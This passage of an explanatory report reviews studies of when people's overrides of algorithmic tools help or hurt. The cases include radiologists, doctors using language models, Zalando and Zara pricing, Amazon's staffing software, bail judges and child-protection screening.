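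This result counts against the hope that operators will at least catch the big mistakes. But participants had only the nine facts that the model had, and nothing on the screen showed them when a student had done far better than those facts suggested. A store manager who knows about the broken tills, by contrast, has information that the model lacks. The participants were also amateurs, and the researchers gave them no feedback, reasoning that operators often get none in practice.

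The experiment also does not settle whether the extra uptake is worth the lost accuracy. Participants who turned down the model got equally good forecasts from a person, so greater uptake could not improve accuracy. If they had instead had to forecast unaided, the experiment's figures suggest that the option to adjust the model's forecasts would lower the overall average error only if unaided forecasts missed by more than about 24 ranks. An organisation might reasonably accept some harmful edits if its staff are much less accurate than the tool and would otherwise refuse to use it.

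### Radiologists and an AI that outperformed most of them

Perhaps experts would do better than students in Zurich. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, is one of the best tests of this. The researchers separately varied whether radiologists assessing chest X-rays saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the contextual information.

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed one of the researchers, Alex Moehring, about the results. The AI, trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays, outperformed roughly three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists. Most of the radiologists would have improved by copying its answers. When they saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards them, but on average they did not improve.

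The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI assistance made radiologists more accurate when its predictions were confident, particularly when it predicted confidently that a patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

Moehring attributes this to the two errors from the previous section, correlation neglect and AI neglect (his term for giving the AI too little weight). Correlation neglect does the most damage when the AI is unsure. Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the risk at 30%. Because both estimates rest on the same shadow, the risk is still 30%, but a radiologist who counts it twice arrives at 62% and may start treating a patient who is probably healthy. If both instead put the risk at 1%, counting the evidence twice lowers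 the estimate to about 0.1%, which is also wrong but leads to the same decision.

AI neglect reduces double-counting, because the radiologist gives the AI little weight. But it also makes her less accurate when the AI is right and she is wrong.

Other professions may make different mistakes. In a related experiment that Moehring describes to Krass, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true, and they did worse than the AI alone on such cases. Their main mistake was trusting their own information too much. Radiologists judged their own skill realistically, probably because they use it every day, but misjudged the AI. Training that corrects one of these errors might do little to correct the other.

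### Doctors and language models

The systems in the meta-analysis mostly predate the language models that doctors now consult. In an early trial of these models in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

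The doctors might have been unskilled at using chatbots. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested part of this explanation with chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short queries. No approach was associated with higher scores.

Later studies found clearer gains over doctors alone, but still none over the model:

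| Study | Doctors alone | Model alone | Doctors with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin conditions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed a version of GPT-4 to work with doctors by comparing its assessment with theirs, listing where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticising both. In a randomised trial with 70 physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who committed to an answer before consulting it scored 82%. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75%.

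The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 90% in its summary and 87% in its results, and reports no significant difference between the AI and the assisted doctors. This is only weak evidence that they were equally good, because the AI's figure is based on just 30 answers. The second opinion also may not have been independent. The researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway.

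In a non-randomised study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a model's answer with links to medical sources, and could then change their own answers. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers.

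The paper's counts imply that the model alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, though the paper doesn't list that figure. In 171 cases the doctor started out wrong and the model was right, and the doctor accepted the correction in 110 and rejected it in 61. In 48 cases the doctor started out right and the model was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 and switched to the wrong one in 17. Doctors would have reached 94% accuracy if they had always known whether to believe the model or themselves. Most of the shortfall came from rejecting good advice, although the study's title refers to accepting bad advice.

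Doctors gave up a right answer mostly when they thought that a cited source supported the model's wrong one. In those cases they kept their own answer only 8 times out of 23, compared with 23 out of 25 when they saw no such support.

A stronger model has not closed the gap. An expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians and GPT-5.4. Each physician wrote plans for six cases of the kind that generalists refer to specialists. They wrote two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Specialists and other physicians had rated thousands of possible actions for these cases. Plans scored higher for including the appropriate actions and leaving out the harmful ones, and errors that could cause severe harm counted more.

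Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. Some barely used the AI, and those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Doctors left many appropriate recommendations from the chat logs out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the answers GPT-5.4 gave them. The doctors had therefore thought of useful things that were missing from the model's answers, which makes complementarity possible.

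The scoring may exaggerate the model's lead. Most of the severe errors in the models' answers were omissions, and a busy doctor may leave out routine advice that a model includes by default. Language models also drafted the list of possible actions and marked the answers. Wu and colleagues checked the marking and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

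*AI Consilium* (2026) finds the same pattern in the randomised trials it summarises. In one of these, a second trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. The paper also cites a review in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them, though with a substantial risk of publication bias. As in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the evidence that AI helps doctors may therefore look stronger than it is.

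All these studies of language models used written cases or questions. Everett and colleagues' doctors pasted theirs straight into the chat, so the model had all the information they had. Wu and colleagues even added details to some cases to make them easier to interpret. The doctors therefore had no private information, which was the one thing that helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. During a consultation, a doctor might notice that a patient is short of breath after walking from the waiting room, and the model would have that information only if she typed it in.

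## What happens when managers and workers override optimised systems?

Some overrides at companies are clearly profitable and others are very costly, and the same people often make both. Most of the students and doctors in the previous section had no information about a case that the tool lacked. Managers and workers often do, because they deal with products, staff and customers every day. But habits, targets and lack of time also lead them to override the system.

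### Discretion at a car-parts retailer

A retailer of replacement car parts ran a field experiment to test the effect of letting its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% (Kesavan and Kushwaha, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, 2020).

The loss came from older parts, whose sales had levelled off or were declining. Merchants increased profitability for parts whose sales were still growing. A likely explanation is that the tool had less sales data for the growing parts. If a car model came out two years ago, its brake pads have little sales history, and a merchant who knows how many of those cars are now on the road can add useful information. For the brake pads of a 15-year-old model, the tool already has years of sales data, and the merchant probably has little more than a hunch to add.

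Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar loss in recruitment. Their paper *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) covers 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule it. Among managers with similar applicants, the more often a manager overruled the test, the less time their hires stayed on average. If managers mostly overruled the test because of something useful they learned in interviews, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The study was not a randomised experiment, though, and managers may care about more than how long people stay.

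### Zalando's discounts

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two much larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. Every week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount. An optimiser then picks a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails, such as a limit on how much a price can change in a week, prevent unreliable forecasts from producing absurd prices.

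Category managers each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They see the algorithm's prices and can override them, but only with lower ones, and they always choose the same discount for every country. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discount suits their country, but not whether individual discounts make sense. At the time of the study, overrides accounted for about 7% of prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

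The single discount for all countries is an obvious weakness. Suppose a coat costs Zalando €50 and sells for €80. In Spain, cutting the price to €60 would raise weekly sales from 10 to 40 and profit from €300 to €400. In Norway, the same cut would raise sales from 10 to 12, and profit would fall from €300 to €120. A manager who cut the price in both countries would earn €520 a week, compared with €600 if she left it alone and €700 if she cut it only in Spain.

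On the other hand, category managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is going out of favour before the sales data show it. In interviews, they said they often used discounts to deal with overstocking. Some also distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

### How to predict a bad override

The researchers needed a way to tell good overrides from bad ones before anyone knew the results. Zalando's software could already predict a product's profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, so they ranked the overrides by the difference between the two predictions. The overrides predicted to do worst against the algorithm's price ranked lowest. In the coat example, the discount in Spain would rank high and the one in Norway low.

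An override can do well on this measure, even though the optimiser uses the same forecast, because guardrails sometimes stop the optimiser from choosing the price the forecast favours. If the coat's price can fall by only €10 a week, the optimiser has to stop at €70 in Spain even though the forecast favours €60. The manager can go straight to €60. Huelden and colleagues believe that many of the good overrides went beyond a guardrail to a price the forecast supported, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

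The ranking depends entirely on the company's own forecast, so it doesn't account for managers' private information. If a manager correctly predicts a change in fashion that the forecast has missed, her override may rank near the bottom, and a filter based on the ranking would block it.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

The first experiment covered only the bottom half of the ranking, to limit the commercial risk. It ran for 15 days and included about 33,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers randomly divided groups of similar products into two sets. They let the managers' discounts through as usual in one set, and blocked the discounts and kept the algorithm's prices in the other. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't change their behaviour because of it.

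The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effect on products that managers had proposed to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, bottom half of the ranking | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
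| Second experiment, all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, bottom half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, top half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is so high partly because profit on these products was low to begin with. The researchers split the products in the first experiment into two halves by rank, and one half was losing money on average with the managers' discounts in place. Blocking the overrides raised profit much less for the better-ranked half, as the ranking predicted.

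The second experiment shows most clearly that some overrides are good. Blocking the top half of overrides reduced profit by about a third, so the managers had been adding value with them. The 11% gain from blocking the bottom half could easily be due to chance, so it only weakly supports the first experiment.

Blocking all overrides reduced revenue on the affected products, but its effect on profit is uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in profit runs from a decrease of about 29% to an increase of about 4%, which suggests a decrease but does not establish one. Across all products, the large majority of which had no overrides, neither revenue nor profit changed significantly.

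Both experiments lasted only about two weeks, which may make the managers look worse than they were. A manager who discounts an overstocked coat gives up profit now to avoid clearing it at a lower price later. If the experiment blocks her discount, the coat stays in the warehouse, and the results don't include any loss on it at the end of the season.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices

Zara, another fashion company, had a pricing tool that recommended revenue-maximising clearance prices. Managers had an incentive to accept its recommendations because Zara paid them in proportion to the revenue they generated. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The company expected managers to follow it voluntarily.

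Many Zara managers did not follow the system's price recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance sales, beginning in the winter of 2010. In that first sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them. Most overrides set a lower price than the system recommended. The typical (median) recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while managers typically cut it by about 20%. Under Zara's rules, a price couldn't go up again during the sale, so a manager who cut it too early couldn't reverse the decision.

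Before they had the tool, managers looked mainly at how long the stock would last, and cut the price if it would outlast the sale. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. This can bring in less money than leaving more of it unsold. For example, if a shop can sell 80 of its 100 shirts at €15 or all 100 at €10, it takes in €1,200 at the higher price and only €1,000 at the lower one.

Managers kept to their old habit after the new tool was introduced. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each additional week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability of an override, and with larger overrides. Overrides also varied with workload. Managers had traditionally merged price categories so that they had fewer prices to set. When they had more categories to deal with, managers at Zara's headquarters overrode the tool more often, while franchise managers,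 if anything, overrode it less.

Zara then changed the managers' screens to show the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that overall revenue also increased. They aimed to explain why managers overrode the tool, so their study provides less evidence on how much each override cost.

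### Large and small changes to a forecast

In many companies, people step in earlier, adjusting the demand forecast rather than the final price or order. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software produced a forecast and planners could then change it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances.

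The planners' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues put down to optimism.

Large changes do better than small ones, even though a large change made without a good reason is worse than a small one. In the strawberry example from the first section, the forecast is 400 punnets, with a standard deviation of 80. If the manager raises it to 420, she improves it only if demand turns out to be above 410, the halfway point. Without new information, the chance of this is about 45%. If she raises it to 520, demand has to be above 460, and the chance is only about 23%.

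Now suppose she knows about a street festival that will raise expected demand to 550. Raising the forecast to 520 then has about an 87% chance of improving it. So large changes probably did well in the four companies because planners seldom made them without a specific reason, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer, whereas a planner can make a small change just because 400 looks a little low.

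Later work with more data is less encouraging. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a conference talk on six studies with around 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) reported that changes typically improved accuracy for only about half of the products. Downward changes again did better than upward ones. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) used a common method to analyse the publicly available data from six studies, asking whether the size of a change indicates useful information and why some companies gain more from adjustments than others.

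The planners also made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors. Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. This reaction is natural but often bad. If a storm reduced strawberry sales last week, that is no reason to expect low sales next week. The broken tills are different because the manager knows that the sales figures are wrong.

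### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

In warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, an algorithm prescribes which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to minimise wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on the whole made packing slower and less efficient.

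Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers override the algorithm's choice of box. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For instance, she might see that a padded jacket can be squashed into a smaller box. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. For example, eight items may fit into the recommended box only if she turns each one the right way round, so after trying for a while she takes a bigger box.

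This differs from the errors in earlier sections because the worker may accept that the items fit and still not manage to fit them in. Telling her to trust the algorithm more would not solve that problem.

The researchers instead trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the packages the model had picked out, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time by 4.5%.

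The old algorithm optimised the use of space in the box but did not account for the time or effort workers needed to fill it. The new one partly corrects this by planning for the difficulty workers have. The improvement applies only to the targeted packages, and workers still moved almost a quarter of those to a larger box.

### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

Amazon is now having a similar dispute about where people should work. In June 2026, Business Insider described the company's Full Facility Load Balancing system. The software checks staffing about every three minutes and identifies workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of that report in the Shopifreaks newsletter. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours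 and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

In July, Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers were ignoring the staffing software's recommendations and working around the system. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese technology site IT之家, some managers wanted to keep more workers in their own areas, either to protect productivity or because they thought they needed more people than the software recommended. Amazon's documents mention overstaffing and managers editing time records to conceal hours.

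The managers' complaints were often quite specific. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the report, lists several:

- The software recommended moving people away after a brief dip in the number of packages, although the work might pick up again minutes later.
- It took workers from critical areas and made it harder to reassign those who were free.
- Some workers had nothing to do while different computer systems caught up with each other.
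- It ignored differences between workers. One manager asked whether it understood that Henry, who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing packages than the small, 67-year-old Henrietta.

*Amazon*, a Greek report by newmoney, describes how one manager asked for the system to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A few minutes afterwards, a product manager agreed to suspend enforcement temporarily.

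Amazon replied that the July report's central premise was incorrect. A spokesperson said the company was testing the software at a few American warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. According to Amazon, some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot, and the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The company also said it would keep improving the software based on tests and employee feedback.

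An internal Amazon document quoted by IT之家 gives enforcement as the ultimate goal for 2026. According to another, good recommendations are not enough, because manual changes and old habits undermine even the best models. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon planned stricter controls to reduce overrides.

No published results show which side is right. The managers' reasons are mixed. Henry and Henrietta are a clear case of private information. The brief dips in volume suggest a fault in the software, since a system that checks every three minutes may react to noise. But a manager who keeps two extra people in case things get busy may be protecting her own area at the expense of a short-staffed one. She can see her own queue of packages but may not see the other area's.

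The documents also claim that Amazon can't meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true. If managers override a recommendation to move five workers, nobody finds out what moving them would have achieved. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it couldn't compare the results with what managers would have achieved. Zalando solved this problem by blocking overrides for some products and allowing them for others. Amazon could similarly block overrides on randomly chosen shifts and allow them on the rest.

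### Lost deliveries in an inventory game

A recent experiment is more favourable to people. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 69 participants in a classroom to manage stock in a computer game. Over many periods, participants ordered a product, earned money on each unit sold and paid to store unsold units. A standard formula recommended an order each period. In some versions, a language model also used the formula's recommendation, the product description and the calendar to suggest its own order, with reasons.

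Each participant played three games based on real sales data, each with a different division of labour. The researchers converted profits into a common score:

| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula recommends, language model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula and language model recommend, person decides | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

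People improved on the formula, and also on the language model when they made the final decision themselves. Occasional guidance was much less useful. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could change this comparison.

One of the games shows how people helped. Some deliveries never arrived, but the formula still counted them as in transit. Suppose the target is 100 units, with 20 on the shelf and 50 supposedly in transit, so the formula orders 30. If those 50 units are lost, the shop needs 80. The language model sometimes detected the loss and sometimes followed the formula. Participants often corrected the error by ordering more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

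This result goes against the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the game gave people unusually good conditions. They saw the outcome of each order before placing the next, which few participants in the earlier experiments did. The formula was also simple and left plenty of room for improvement, because it started with only five past sales figures and assumed that demand would stay much the same. Managers may have much less room to improve on a sophisticated forecast.

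The benefit also varied by game. The researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the language model than the model would have done alone, and better than they would have done with just the formula's recommendation. But averaged over all participants, this gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

### When overrides pay

Overrides tend to improve results when someone can identify a specific fact the system lacks or a restriction it can't get around. The lost deliveries are the clearest example. The car parts with growing sales probably fit this pattern too, as do Zalando's better discounts if Huelden and colleagues are right about the guardrails. In the forecasting studies, a larger change may be a rough sign that the planner had such a reason.

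Overrides tend to lose money when people apply a general habit to many different cases. Zara's managers tried to clear the shelves regardless of the effect on revenue, and Zalando's gave the same discount in every country. Such habits save time for managers who have hundreds of prices to set, but the habits ignore detailed differences between cases that the software handles well.

The direction of overrides is more informative than their frequency. Private information should sometimes favour a higher number and sometimes a lower one, so if nearly all of an operator's changes go the same way, either she or the system probably has a consistent bias. Zara's managers mostly cut prices, and the planners in the four companies were too ready to raise forecasts. Both patterns could come from wanting or hoping to sell more. But in the inventory game, participants who kept ordering more than the language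 model recommended were often right, because deliveries had gone missing. A company that notices a one-sided pattern therefore has to compare the results before deciding whether to correct the person or the software.

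## Do judges and caseworkers improve on risk scores?

In a large study of one American city, most bail judges did worse than the risk score they were overriding, although a few did better. Child-protection workers have a better record, probably because they know things about a family that the score leaves out. Both results are harder to establish than those from shops and warehouses, where ordering too much leaves unsold stock that can be counted. A court that jails a man before his trial, for example, never learns whether he would have fled.

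### The outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Risk scores help by estimating the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Only released defendants can do either, so the court's records contain no outcomes for the people it detained. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have recorded outcomes.

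Suppose a judge releases 100 of 120 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 100. Both would release the same 90 defendants, of whom 12 go on to misbehave. The judge also releases ten people whom the algorithm would have detained, and three of them misbehave, so her misconduct rate is 15%. The algorithm would instead have released ten people whom she jailed. Its rate would have been 12% if none of those ten had misbehaved and 22% if all of them had. We can't tell from the judge's records whether she did better or worse than the algorithm, because we don't know how the ten people she jailed would have behaved if released.

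Scoring the algorithm on only the 90 people the judge released makes it look better than it is if the ten she jailed were riskier than the rest, and she may have had good reasons for jailing them.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) develops a way to estimate the missing outcomes, namely whether detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. In the 2023 working-paper version, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of those defendants are assumed to have misbehaved.

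### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. They usually decided before the hearing, using a written report that contained the scores, the factors behind them and some facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge or signs of mental illness.

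The first step is to compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate. A judge may release more people than the algorithm recommends because she thinks jail does more harm, which doesn't make her a bad predictor. If she releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. The two misconduct rates will be the same if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, and hers will be lower if she is better at telling who will misbehave.

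The next step is to estimate the misconduct rate among the defendants the algorithm would release, including those whom judges detained. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, and each judge saw a similar mix of people. If one judge releases every defendant below a certain score, the outcomes for that whole group are known. Because her defendants resemble the other judges', the group's misconduct rate is also a good estimate for their defendants below that score.

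At low scores, some judges release everyone. For broader groups, the researchers have to extrapolate by plotting each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitting a straight line, and extending it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

Finally, they repeat this for other score cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and measure how far each judge's misconduct rate is above or below the algorithm's at the same release rate. They also correct for chance, since some judges had few cases. The estimates for individual judges are still too noisy to grade each judge, so the main results are averages and shares of judges.

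The weak point is the assumption that the line continues straight to a 100% release rate. In one check, the researchers extrapolated only to the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for the best and worst cases among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

Judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% beat it. Nearly 70% did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random, though this estimate is much less certain than the others (standard error 14 percentage points).

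Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released. Taken literally, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the judges jailed safer people than they released. But this result is sensitive to small errors in the 14.7% estimate. If the true figure were 16.7%, which is two standard errors higher, about 21% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

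Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who did one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for similar defendants. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict which judges were better, although former police officers were less likely to be. The researchers also built models to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that information the algorithm lacked helped the better judges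 and misled the weaker ones.

The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as posing a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

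The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a stranger arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

The better judges also set monetary bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. If these measures prevented some misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from helping people after release rather than from predicting who was dangerous. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on what the better judges did suggestive.

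### Were the judges aiming at something else?

The law lets bail judges in this city consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily defend an override by citing an aim that the score leaves out. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may pursue several aims at once. Bail judges might still have other aims, and the researchers tested some of them.

A judge who cares about violence but not missed court dates would look bad on a measure that combines the two. So the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests, and arrests for violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

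When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup. Differences in leniency between these groups therefore do not seem to explain the judges' poor results, since a judge could be more lenient towards one group and still predict well within each. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, because the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

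These tests can't measure every aim a judge may have. A judge who breaks the rules to release a father so that he can keep his job would look inaccurate. The data also count a new arrest as a new crime, although arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. But neither point explains why judges would jail more people after hearing about a crime committed by someone else.

### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

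Child-protection workers have dealt better with faulty scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. The highest-risk reports are labelled "mandatory", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate one needs a supervisor's approval.

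For a while, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, such as zeros for events that had happened. Many scores were only slightly off, but some were badly wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

Workers investigated almost 60% of the reports that showed a score between 11 and 15 but should have had a higher one, compared with about 30% of the other reports in that range. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

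The workers had a clear advantage over the tool because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

In the study, the correct score is the one the tool would have given without the fault, so catching these errors doesn't mean that workers could improve on the tool when it was working properly. There is some evidence that their judgement was sound. Among families with scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case after an investigation for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But this comparison is also affected by selective labels, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they never visited.

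### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided much of this problem by running a randomised trial in a large Colorado county and using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a child's family. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate each report. For a random half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal to foster care. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

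Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. The evidence for both effects is moderate (*p* = 0.07 and *p* = 0.046).

Teams that saw the risk score didn't carry out more investigations than teams that didn't, nor did they investigate more of the children with high scores. Among children whose families weren't investigated, however, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. Random assignment had made the two groups of families similar at the start, so this difference suggests that the score helped teams choose which families not to investigate.

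Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped teams who didn't follow it by saving them some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so that they could think about what had changed. Teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and recent events more often in their notes, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. A high score also doesn't mean that another visit would help. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score.

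The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because legal and practical constraints ruled that out. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool would have outperformed the tool alone, but the trial did not test this. The evidence is firmer that teams did better with the score than without it.

The contrast with the bail judges is plausible given what each group knew. The social workers had an account of the current danger that the score lacked, and they discussed it until they agreed. The judges decided from a short report, and the algorithm had already used much of it.

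### What college advisers learned in meetings

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) also concerns private information. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, five advisers gave 520 students intensive advising, supported by a tool that flagged students at risk. After four years, these students had earned better grades and more credits than those with ordinary advisers.

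The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't separate the effect of the advisers' judgement from the effects of the tool and the extra meetings. Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs of that judgement in the records of 5,269 meetings. If students whom advisers refer for help go on to do better or worse than students with the same grades, test scores and family finances who aren't referred, the advisers may have been acting on information that an algorithm didn't have. For example, a student might have told her adviser that she had lost her job.

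Five kinds of intervention passed this test. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were "plausibly" based on such knowledge. The advisers often mentioned money problems, personal circumstances and career plans in their notes, which supports this estimate.

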